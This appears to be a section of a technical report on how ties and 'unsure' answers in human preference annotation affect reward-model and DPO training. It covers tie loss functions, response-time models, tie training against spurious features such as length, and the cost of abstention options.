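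Ties still appear in HelpSteer3-Preference because of how the scores were combined. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those scores differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. The final score can therefore be zero only if all three people said "slightly better" but disagreed about which reply was better.

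This procedure can turn coin flips into apparent agreement. Suppose every annotator finds a pair equally good and picks "slightly better" for a random side. The chance that the dataset records a tie depends on how many people judged the pair:

| Annotators | Recorded as a tie | Recorded as a slight preference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

With five annotators, at least three must pick the same side, and the procedure keeps those three. Adding annotators therefore makes random answers look more like a preference. For the same reason, the share of zeros in the dataset is a poor estimate of how often annotators were undecided.

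In the same data, the use of mild answers seems to depend on who collects them. Scores peaked near −2 and 2 in the general, science and coding parts, but near zero in the multilingual part. A different company recruited the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that training by the company used for the other parts encouraged stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between replies.

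*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured ties more directly by having 87 people compare pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Participants chose "about the same", one of five possible answers, for 148 of 821 pairs (18%), even though the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. Only 291 judgments (35%) were clear enough for the researchers to use in training and testing their model.

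Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again:

| First answer | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |

A person who chose one reply 71% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat their choice about 59% of the time. This modest agreement is therefore compatible with a considerable lean toward one reply, but with only 29 pairs it is also compatible with choosing at random. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some who did not repeat their choice may have moved to a tie instead of reversing their preference.

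### Disagreement without indecision

Annotators may disagree about a pair because the two options are close or because they hold firm, opposing preferences. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in preference data into four broad classes: unclear tasks, differences in response style, differing views on whether the model should have refused, and annotation errors. They concluded that most disagreements were not random noise.

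Repeated judgments by the same person are better evidence of indecision. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rated replies or prompts on a scale of about 100 points. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

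Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the person had seen the same prompt and reply. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They classified 25 of the 44 pairs as "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In this report's terms, a non-attitude produces a coin flip and a constructed preference produces a weak signal.

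The researchers selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts, including the 57% classed as non-attitudes, don't measure how common each kind of answer is among all ratings. They also separated the two classes largely by content, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about. Their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes therefore follows mostly from how they defined the classes.

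Unstable answers may also be biased. In the PluriHarms analysis, annotators who were less consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. If these annotators often had no real view, their answers were not fair coin flips, and collecting more of them would not cancel the bias. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

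Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent annotations, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They accept that some instability is compatible with a real preference. An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. Their analysis doesn't show whether people would have pressed "unsure" on the items they rated inconsistently, so it can't establish whether an abstain button would filter those items out.

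### Hesitation as a silent signal

Response time might reveal indecision without an extra button, since people tend to take longer over close choices. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by an amount a. The evidence moves towards the better option at an average speed equal to the utility gap d. This gives

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}},\qquad \text{average decision time}=\frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad)$$

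The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so forced answers to close pairs are weak signals. The average time is longest, at a², when the gap is zero. The average choice, scored as 1 for A and −1 for B, divided by the average time equals d/a. A learner can therefore estimate the size of a preference even if the person always chooses the same option.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this relationship to train reward models. When a = 1, their formulas imply the following information about a pair's gap from each answer. (A gap of 1 here corresponds to a gap of 2 in the earlier Bradley–Terry tables.)

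| Gap d | Better option chosen | Information from choice alone | From choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Response time adds nothing at the boundary, because average decision time is nearly flat there. A utility gap of 0.1 shortens it by only about 0.3%. Response time adds most on clear pairs, where the choice is predictable but its speed is not. If utility is a weighted sum of features, a learner can estimate the weights from clear pairs and use them to locate the boundary. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the usual method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially.

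*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reached a similar conclusion in simulations based on three datasets of human choices and response times. The learner had a fixed amount of the person's time to find the best option, and using response times consistently reduced its mistakes. A learner that concentrated on close pairs and ignored response times did worst, partly because close choices take longer. The simulated responses came from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant, so these tests show what response times can add if people follow the model.

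*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same relationship to adapt a model to a new person's preferences. It proves that the person's choices alone are not always enough for this, but that adding response times removes this obstacle under the drift-diffusion model.

Real response times have been less useful for language models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs only the order of the times, not their exact relationship to utility. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for faster answers. With simulated response times, it matched standard training using 61% to 83% of the data.

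They then tried several measures of preference strength on MultiPref, which has four annotations for each pair:

| Measure of strength | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Response time | No useful signal |
| Annotator's own rating, clear or slight | 0.6 points higher on a reward-model benchmark, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 points higher, or the same score with about 30% fewer pairs |

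Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which added time to every response. Reading time probably adds more noise when replies are long. Agreement worked best, but it requires several annotations per pair, so a developer who would otherwise collect one answer per pair saves no queries by using 30% fewer pairs. The method discards ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that a learner could treat them as further evidence of a small gap.

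Response time could still help to interpret abstentions. A person who presses "unsure" before they could have read both replies is probably avoiding the work, while one who presses it after a long comparison may have found the replies close. A data collector could test this by checking whether slow abstentions occur more often than fast ones on pairs that similar annotators also find close.

### Which conditions hold for model outputs

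There is some indirect evidence that people declare more ties when chatbot replies are closer in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the results for three language models, all given the same instructions about using stored information, were:

| Model that wrote both replies | Ties | Lead of the more popular kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.1% | 9.2 points, with memory |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.4% | 11.6 points, with memory |
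| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 28.8 points, without memory |

Ties were most common where preferences were most evenly split, as monotonicity would predict. But there were only three groups, and an even split can also come from people with firm, opposing preferences. The pattern did not hold when the researchers varied the instructions. Instructions to use memory aggressively produced a clear preference against it, while conservative instructions produced an almost even split, yet ties were about as common under both.

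There is somewhat better evidence that answers become more reliable with distance from the boundary. Wrong answers were rare in the three-answer perception experiments, and "much better" judgments of chatbot replies were more repeatable than "slightly better" ones. Neither result determines β, the exponent for how quickly answers become reliable with distance, because that would require measuring accuracy at several known distances.

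Steepness hasn't been tested for model outputs, and the perception data give little reason to expect it, so a developer should plan for the 1/ε² rate rather than a faster one. We also don't know whether these abstentions are fresh or persistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their judgments, but only on pairs for which they had first stated a preference, so their answers don't show whether someone who declares a tie would do so again.

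None of these studies asked people who called two chatbot replies equally good to choose one anyway. The vision test suggests that such answers would be a mix of weak signals and guesses, in proportions that depend on how readily people abstain. Measuring this mix directly would take only about 1,700 judgments. At a tie rate of 18%, they would produce the roughly 300 ties needed to detect a lean at a gap of 1, provided the ties came from pairs with gaps that large.

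## Training reward models and policies on ties

When an annotator declares a tie, the query has been used, and the developer must decide what to do with the pair. Chen and colleagues say developers commonly discard such pairs. The developers of Llama 3 trained only on pairs in which one reply was "better" or "significantly better". For Qwen2, a reward model picked the best and worst of several replies, which kept close pairs out of the training data.

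Keeping ties can improve a model in three ways. A tie adds information if it shows that a utility gap is small. It removes noise if the annotator would otherwise have answered at random. It can also act as regularization by limiting how far training moves the model, though a developer can get this effect without ties by raising the DPO penalty β.

### Losses for a tied pair

Let g be the score the model gives A minus the score it gives B. The usual loss is −log σ(g) when the annotator prefers A and −log σ(−g) when they prefer B. These are the main options for a tie, with b and ν set so that equally good replies tie half the time:

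| Treatment | Loss on a tied pair | Pull at g = 1 | Pull at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick a winner at random | −log σ(g) or −log σ(−g) | −0.27 or 0.73 | −0.05 or 0.95 |
| Half-and-half target | −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g) | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Rao–Kupper tie, b = ln 3 | −log[σ(g + b) − σ(g − b)] | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Davidson tie, ν = 1 | −log[2ν / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν)] | 0.12 | 0.32 |

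The pull is the gradient of the loss with respect to g. When it is positive, training reduces g. For the last three treatments, it is

$$\sigma(g)-\tfrac12,\qquad \sigma(g+b)+\sigma(g-b)-1,\qquad \frac{\sinh(g/2)}{2\cosh(g/2)+2\nu}$$

Each of these derivatives is zero when the scores are equal and otherwise has the same sign as the score difference g, so training pulls the two scores together. Picking the winner of a tie at random has the same average effect as the half-and-half target but adds noise. When the scores are equal, it pushes them apart, because the derivative is either 0.5 or −0.5.

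The loss for the half-and-half target is also the limit of Davidson's tie loss as ν approaches 0, apart from a constant.

Tie models also change the loss on clear pairs, because a stated preference now has to be more likely than both a tie and the opposite preference. At a reward gap of g = 2, the gradient that widens the gap between the preferred and rejected replies has magnitude 0.12 under the ordinary loss, 0.29 under Rao–Kupper and 0.27 under Davidson. The model therefore keeps separating clear pairs while it pulls tied ones together.

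The treatment of ties also affects the size of the gap that the model learns. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the learner has unlimited responses to the pair:

| Treatment of ties | Learned gap, Rao–Kupper annotator | Learned gap, Davidson annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Random winner or half-and-half | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Correct tie model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties does not bias the estimated reward gap between responses A and B if the annotator follows Davidson's model, in which allowing ties leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. A Rao–Kupper annotator picks a response only when the perceived gap is large enough, so an estimate from the remaining answers is larger than the true gap.

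For the Davidson annotator with ν = 1, counting each tie as half a win for each response halves every gap between the learned rewards. In DPO this has the same effect as doubling β. With enough data, a developer could get the same model by dropping the ties and doubling β, so any improvement from training on ties this way would be due to regularization.

### Why finer answers can make learning easier

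The half-and-half target is one example of ordinal feedback, in which annotators grade how strongly they prefer a reply. The developer converts each grade into a target z between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

$$-z\log\sigma(g)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-g)$$

If the average grade equals the probability that an annotator would choose A when forced, graded answers have the same average as forced ones but vary less, so the learner needs fewer of them.

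For example, suppose 40% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% declare a tie. If the undecided annotators flip a coin when forced to choose, A gets 60% of the answers on average. Recording ties as ½ gives the same average but removes the noise from the coin flips, so by the variance formulas given earlier, the learner needs 42% fewer answers to estimate it equally well.

The argument fails if the forced answers would have been weak signals. Suppose 70% of the undecided annotators would have chosen A. Forced answers would then favour A 68% of the time, but recording each tie as ½ still gives a target of 60%, which removes part of the preference along with the noise.

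*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares two of these treatments in tests of which of two language models people prefer. In a typical comparison, 11% of judgments were ties, and ties were more common when the models were more closely matched. For closely matched models, counting ties as half-votes instead of dropping them reduced the preference margin from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the estimated number of judgments needed to detect a preference 90% of the time from 186 to 300.

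This increase probably overstates how many extra judgments are needed to keep ties. The figure of 186 excludes tied judgments, while the figure of 300 appears to be based on treating a half-vote as equally noisy as a win or a loss. A tie rate of 21% would explain the smaller margin. At that rate, both treatments need about 235 judgments once ties count as queries and half-votes have their true, lower variance.

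### DPO with a tie model

In DPO, the scores measure how far the policy has moved from its starting model, which affects what a tie teaches it. If γ is the probability that annotators prefer A, the ideal policy π* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When γ is one half, the last factor is 1, so the policy should keep the starting model's ratio. If the starting model is four times as likely to write A as B, a tie trains the policy to keep that ratio. Chen and colleagues use this result to explain why ties act as regularization.

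For their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues used the language model BLOOMZ to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the training pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO, then used it to find the closest pair for each prompt. About 15% of these training pairs were ties.

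One experiment added tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, treating the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the winner. This made the results worse at almost every distance from the starting model. The tiny score differences may have been mostly noise, but the loss still trained the model to separate the replies.

Models trained on both clear pairs and ties with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss performed about as well as models trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. At a given distance from the starting model, they performed better.

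The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise ties among new Chinese–English translations. These are the results with β = 0.1, using the Rao–Kupper formula to turn each score gap into a prediction:

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Standard deviation of score gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
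| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations an average score gap of 0.7, but some gaps were very large, in both directions. For many pairs with almost identical quality scores, the model predicted with near certainty that one translation was better. Dropping ties from the training data may therefore produce a model that gives equally good replies very different scores.

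The 2025 published version of Chen and colleagues' paper reports improvements over ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning, beyond those from staying closer to the starting model. In the new translation test, they counted two translations as tied if different quality measures ranked them differently. Such ties may reflect incomparability more than closeness in quality, since each translation could be better in a different respect. Training on these ties improved scores on every quality measure.

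The mathematics test used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a model that initially solved 70.9% of them. The researchers sampled eight answers to each problem and, if all eight were correct, used a random pair as a tie. They attribute the improvement to the model remaining correct more often on problems it could already solve. This effect looks like regularization. Ordinary DPO leaves out such problems because they have no wrong answer to reject, so its training data doesn't prevent the model's behaviour on them from changing.

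*Beyond Pairs* (2026) also uses GSM8K, but removes comparisons between tied answers instead of modelling them. Its method, GraphDPO, compares correct answers only with incorrect ones. Some earlier methods for learning from several answers at once, such as PRO, rank them all in a strict order, which is arbitrary when several are correct. GraphDPO scored 3.60 points higher than PRO, but it also combines the comparisons differently, so removing arbitrary orderings may not account for the whole gain.

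In all of these experiments, the researchers defined ties using automatic scores or known answers. The results are evidence about how ties can be used in training, but they don't show whether ties declared by people would work as well.

### Separating good ties from bad ones

Neither a tie nor a preference between two replies indicates whether they are excellent or terrible. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, an ICML 2026 paper, lets annotators declare a tie when they can't reliably tell two replies apart, then sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad". Its training objectives use these categories to move the policy towards high-reward replies while limiting unreliable updates.

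Splitting ties into "both good" and "both bad" adds information that no number of pairwise preferences would provide. If both replies are good, a developer has reason to make them more likely, for example by fine-tuning on them, whereas the policy should make them less likely if both are bad. A tie loss treats the two cases identically because it depends only on the gap between the replies' scores.

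In the paper, small models that could declare ties provided better supervision than larger models or human experts who had to pick one of two replies. The paper's explanation is that a forced choice adds noise when the difference between the replies is too small for the annotator to detect.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a small model can distinguish the replies in 60% of pairs and is right about 90% of those, while a larger model can distinguish 70% and is right about 92%. Both flip a coin on the remaining pairs if they have to choose. Using channel capacity, as in the earlier comparison of missing and random answers, each query provides this much information:

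| Annotator | Forced choice | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.17 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Larger model | 0.27 bits | 0.42 bits |

The smaller model with ties beats the larger one without them, although the larger model is better when both use the same format. The smaller model's advantage depends on the assumption that the larger model's forced answers on close pairs are coin flips. If those answers leaned towards the better reply, they would provide more than 0.27 bits.

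The paper's finding compares annotators who used different formats, so it doesn't show that small models are better judges than large models or people. It also combines the effects of eliciting ties, dividing them into good and bad ties, and using them in a different training objective. To isolate the effect of the format, a developer would have to give the same annotator both formats and keep the rest of the training unchanged. The finding concerns the quality of the trained policy, so it doesn't establish how many queries the tie option saved.

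The paper also finds that undetectable differences are common in existing benchmarks, and reports gains from modelling these ties without relabelling the data. A developer who already has such a dataset would need no new queries to do this.

### Why models learn features that only correlate with value

Ties can also show that a difference between two replies doesn't matter. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) divide the features of a reply into causal ones, which determine its value, and spurious ones, which only correlate with value in the training data. Length is spurious if better replies happen to be longer but the extra length doesn't make them better.

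They analyse DPO for a model whose scores are weighted sums of features. Let μ be the average difference in features between preferred and rejected replies, and let Σ contain the average products of these differences. If the scaled score gaps stay small, training changes the weights by an amount θ̃ that satisfies

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

A spurious feature can gain weight if preferred replies have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a causal feature.

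Suppose annotators always choose the better reply and ignore length. The quality gap is 0.5 in half the pairs and 1.5 in the other half. At both gaps, the better reply is one unit longer 80% of the time and one unit shorter otherwise. Solving the equation gives length about 23% as much weight as quality.

The model learns to put some weight on length even though the annotators made no mistakes. They are equally certain about every pair, but a score based on quality alone produces a gap three times as large in one half of the pairs as in the other. Adding some weight on length widens the gap in most of the close pairs, which reduces the loss.

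Moya and colleagues prove that spurious features "generically" receive some weight, meaning in all but special cases. One exception important for preference learning arises when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model based on quality alone, length does not help predict their choices once quality is known, and the trained model can represent quality correctly. The true weights then minimise the average loss, so with unlimited data, training adds no weight on length, however strongly length correlates with quality. The annotators' errors help because their frequency indicates how small the quality gap is. Forced answers that carry this kind of weak signal can therefore protect against learning spurious features.

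When a model gives weight to spurious features, more data of the same kind doesn't remove that weight. Moya and colleagues divide the error after deployment into two parts. One comes from the finite sample size n and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a small bias that depends on the training settings. The other comes from correlations that held in training but changed afterwards, and no amount of data from the original distribution reduces it.

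### Tie training

Moya and colleagues' remedy is tie training, which adds pairs of equally good replies that differ in spurious features. The developer picks each pair's winner at random and trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

Labelling ties at random deliberately adds noise to the data. Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good replies higher by 1. As the first table shows, a label that favours the longer reply widens this gap with a gradient of 0.27, and a label that favours the shorter one narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. Random labels favour each reply equally often, so on average they reduce the weight on length. They don't reduce the weight on quality in this way because the replies don't differ in quality.

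The labels must be balanced. If the longer reply won most of the ties, the added pairs would teach the model to prefer length.

In the example above, making ties 30% of the data reduces the weight on length from 23% to 14% of the weight on quality. Making them half the data reduces it to 9%. More generally, let t be the share of ties, λ₀ the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and σ² the same average in tied pairs. If each spurious feature varies equally and independently within each kind of pair, the total spurious weight falls to at most this fraction of its original size:

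$$\frac{(1-t)\lambda_0}{(1-t)\lambda_0+t\sigma^2}$$

When 30% of pairs are ties, the fraction is 70% if tied and ordinary pairs have the same spurious variation, but 32% if tied pairs have five times as much. A developer with a limited number of ties should therefore choose pairs whose two items differ greatly in features that shouldn't matter.

The theorem behind this result has demanding assumptions:

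- Preferences must stay the same when only spurious features change.
- The scores must be weighted sums of fixed features, and training must keep the scaled score gaps small.
- Tied replies must have identical causal features and random labels.
- A further regularity condition must hold, and the bound on deployment error also requires that the training and deployment data not be too different.

The theorem guarantees an improvement for every possible change in correlation only when there is one spurious feature. With several, it only limits the worst-case effect of such a change.

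### Experiments with tie training

The first experiments in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) used linear models with five causal and five spurious features. These models closely match the theory. The paper reports that training on ties cut the spurious weights to a third of their former size.

Moya and colleagues then trained a neural network on mixed features, so that the inputs didn't show which features were causal. In the hardest test, they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and value. Ordinary DPO was correct about 25% of the time, and Thornley and colleagues report that increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. With ties making up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs. With little data, ties made no visible difference,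 because errors from the small sample were larger than those from the changed correlation.

The third experiment trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, rating and amenities determined a hotel's value. Details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with value. The tests kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it:

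| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

These models trained on ties in addition to the full set of clear preferences, so they also had more training data. Thornley and colleagues argue that the extra data doesn't explain the improvement, because extra clear preferences hadn't helped the neural network and the two kinds of ties produced different results with the same amount of data. The comparison between the two kinds of ties is more convincing because it uses the same language model and task.

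The tied hotels were only approximately equal in value, which suggests that the method doesn't need exact ties. But the researchers constructed the hotel examples and knew which features mattered, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people judge real chatbot replies.

Chen and colleagues' finding that ordinary DPO performs worse with ties is compatible with these results, because their experiments differed in two ways. They chose the winner of each tied pair based on a small difference in score, whereas tie training chooses it at random. They also tested the models on the kind of task used in training, but the main benefit of tie training appears when correlations change. In the hotel experiment, it barely affected accuracy while the training correlation held.

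### Can annotators find the right ties?

Thornley and colleagues suggest two sources of ties. A developer could keep the pairs that annotators call equally good, which the researchers believe some companies already collect and discard. Or a model could change a reply in many ways without changing its quality, and annotators could check that the two versions are equally good. The tied replies may then differ in spurious features that the developer has never thought of. This is the method's main advantage over building pairs in which the better reply is, for example, shorter, since that works only for features the developer can identify.

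If a developer instead asks annotators to look harder and decide which of two close replies is slightly better, spurious features are especially likely to influence their answers. For example, if annotators with no real preference tend to pick the longer reply, their forced answers increase the weight that training puts on length. Replacing those answers with balanced random labels avoids this. But on the weak-signal account, random labels also discard whatever the annotators could tell about quality.

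The harder problem is that annotators judge ties by how good replies appear. Suppose one reply contains a subtle error that the annotator misses and a small weakness that the annotator notices, but its polished style makes up for the weakness. The annotator may call the two replies equally good. Training on this pair teaches the model that the error doesn't matter and how much polish makes up for a real weakness. Polish, a spurious feature, has influenced the judgment, which violates the assumption that preferences depend only on causal features.

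Tie training addresses features that the model wrongly picks up from correct judgments, but it can't correct wrong judgments. More careful judgments help to some extent. If annotators favour polished replies after a quick reading but not after an hour of checking, ties based on the careful check can reduce the weight the model gives to polish. They can't correct an error that the careful check also misses.

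DPO measures changes from the starting model, so a balanced tie pulls the policy towards that model's ratio of probabilities for the two replies, not towards equal probabilities. If the starting model already favours long replies, training on ties discourages a stronger preference for length but doesn't remove the existing one. A separately trained reward model's scores aren't measured against a starting model, so ties pull the scores for the two replies towards equality.

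### Measuring whether ties save queries

Most of these experiments measure the quality of the final model, which doesn't show how many queries ties save:

| Source | Who or what identifies ties | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Automatic scores, a trained model or known answers | Task performance and distance from the starting model |
| *Beyond Pairs* | Known answers | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
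| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | Annotators, or existing benchmark data | Quality of the trained policy |
| Moya and colleagues | Researchers who know each option's value | Accuracy when correlations change |

Moya and colleagues come closest to measuring accuracy per query, because they plot accuracy against the number of training pairs, but they generated the ties themselves. If an annotator declares ties on 18% of pairs, as in the study of replies with stored information, collecting 1,000 ties takes about 5,600 queries. The other 4,600 or so queries provide clear preferences, so collecting the ties requires few extra queries if the developer needs those preferences anyway.

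Saravanan and colleagues proved that abstentions reveal how many annotators are undecided, which anonymous forced answers can't. Training with a half-and-half target loses this information, because an even split between firm preferences produces the same average loss as a unanimous tie. A tie model can distinguish the two because it gives ties their own probability.

One experiment could separate the three possible gains. A developer would run the test for a lean described earlier, in which anyone who declares a tie must then choose anyway, on 10,000 pairs. The same pairs provide five training sets, which differ only in how they treat the ties:

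| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| Second answers against random winners | Whether forced answers carry a signal or a bias |
| Random winners against half-and-half targets | The cost of the noise in random labels |
| Half-and-half targets against dropped ties | The value of keeping the tied pairs |
| Tie model against half-and-half targets | The value of modelling ties as a separate response |

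The developer would need to tune β separately for each training set. Otherwise, ties might appear to add information when they only kept the model closer to its starting point. Repeating the training with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 pairs would show how many queries each method needs to reach a given accuracy. The tests should include pairs in which length and style no longer correlate with quality, since a benefit from tie training might not appear on data that resembles the training set.

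## The cost of feedback when abstention is allowed

A developer pays for annotators' time, so the format that needs the fewest queries isn't always the cheapest. Suppose an answer costs c and an abstention costs c⊥. If the annotator abstains on a fraction r of queries, n queries cost

$$n\big[(1-r)\,c+r\,c_\bot\big]$$

and each answer effectively costs c + c⊥·r/(1 − r). At the 18% tie rate in the study of replies with stored information, a $1 answer effectively costs $1.22 if abstentions cost the same as answers, and $1.11 if they cost half as much.

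An honest abstention usually takes almost as long as an answer. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on interfaces for comparing replies, points out that annotators normally have to understand the conversation and read both replies before choosing. An annotator who then finds the replies equally good has already done most of the work. Abstaining saves much time only when the annotator can tell early that they can't judge a pair, for instance because it is in a language they don't read.

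The cost of a tie can determine whether forced choice or a tie button is cheaper. On the weak-signal account, adding a tie button reduces the information an annotator with b = 2 gives per query on equally good replies from 0.250 to 0.185, so forced choice is cheaper if all responses cost the same. But 76% of this annotator's responses would be ties, so the tie button is cheaper if a tie costs less than about two thirds as much as an answer.

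### When paying for "unsure" saves money

*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) analyses a case in which "unsure" costs as much as an answer. Each question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. The developer puts each question to annotators drawn at random from a crowd with mean accuracy μ and takes a majority vote.

If everyone answers, the number of responses needed is of order

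$$\frac{1}{(2\mu-1)^2}$$

This is because right answers lead wrong ones by about n(2μ − 1) after n responses, and the lead has to exceed random fluctuations of about √n. Now suppose that only annotators with accuracy of at least T answer, and that they make up a fraction η of the crowd. The rest say "unsure" and the developer pays them anyway. The cost is then of order

$$\frac{1}{(2T-1)^2\,\eta}$$

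With T = 0.8 and η = 0.2, this is about 14. Whether that is a good price depends on what the other 80% of annotators would have contributed. The table assumes that the best 20% are right exactly 80% of the time:

| Mean accuracy μ | Accuracy of the other 80% | Cost if everyone answers | Cost if only the best 20% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49% | 100 | 14 |
| 0.56 | 50% | 69 | 14 |
| 0.63 | 59% | 15 | 14 |
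| 0.70 | 68% | 6 | 14 |

If the annotators who choose "unsure" would otherwise guess at random, offering that option cuts the cost by a factor of 1/η, or five. If they would be right 68% of the time, it more than doubles the cost. Allowing abstention and requiring an answer cost the same when these annotators would be right about 59% of the time, so even fairly weak answers are worth collecting when an answer costs the same as an abstention.

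These figures leave out constants. With the constants included, Ding and Zhou's bounds for 95% reliability are 639 responses at μ = 0.55 and 47 at μ = 0.7 if everyone answers, compared with 238 with the "unsure" option. These bounds are conservative, and calculating the majority vote directly gives about 270 and 15 responses if everyone answers and 35 with the option. The ratios between these numbers are close to those in the table.

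A lower price for "unsure" would change the comparison. If it costs a fraction k of an answer, the cost with the option becomes

$$\frac{1}{(2T-1)^2}\left(1+k\,\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)$$

At μ = 0.7, allowing abstention saves money only if k is below about 0.31. A careful annotator who has read both replies would probably not accept a price that low.

The analysis assumes that all questions are equally hard, that annotators are honest, that μ is above one half and that no annotator's accuracy is below μ − ½. It starts from an ideal case in which annotators' accuracy determines who answers. In practice annotators have to decide whether to answer based on their own confidence, so Ding and Zhou also assume that confidence and accuracy are positively correlated. They give annotators a short unpaid test with known answers and exclude anyone who makes a mistake.

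Their formula for the threshold depends on the mean μ and variance σ² of accuracy in the crowd:

$$T=\mu+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-4\sigma^2}}$$

For a crowd with mean accuracy 0.52, the threshold is 0.79 if the variance is 0.12, but 0.68 if it is 0.048. A more varied crowd contains more good annotators, so the developer can set a higher threshold. In simulations with crowds like these, the "unsure" option reduced the number of annotators needed for an accurate vote, and it helped most in the most varied crowd. Ding and Zhou did not test the option on people.

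The biggest obstacle to applying the model to preferences is its assumption that all questions are equally hard. Under that assumption, an "unsure" response identifies a weak annotator, and asking a better one solves the problem. But if every annotator is equally likely to choose either option in a pair, μ and T are both one half and both costs are infinite. A better annotator can't help in that case, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop asking.

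### Paying annotators to abstain honestly

Annotators who earn nothing for abstaining have a reason to guess, while those who earn the same for every response have a reason to press "unsure" without reading. Ding and Zhou suggest paying an amount T between 0 and 1 for "unsure", 1 for an answer that agrees with the final majority, and nothing for any other answer. An annotator who has probability p of agreeing with the majority expects to earn p by answering, so abstaining pays more when p is below T.

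This rule still pays annotators well for doing no work. At T = 0.8, an annotator earns 80 cents by pressing "unsure" immediately, and only 10 cents more by reading carefully enough to be right 90% of the time. If used for preferences, the rule would also pay annotators for predicting the majority's preference instead of reporting their own.

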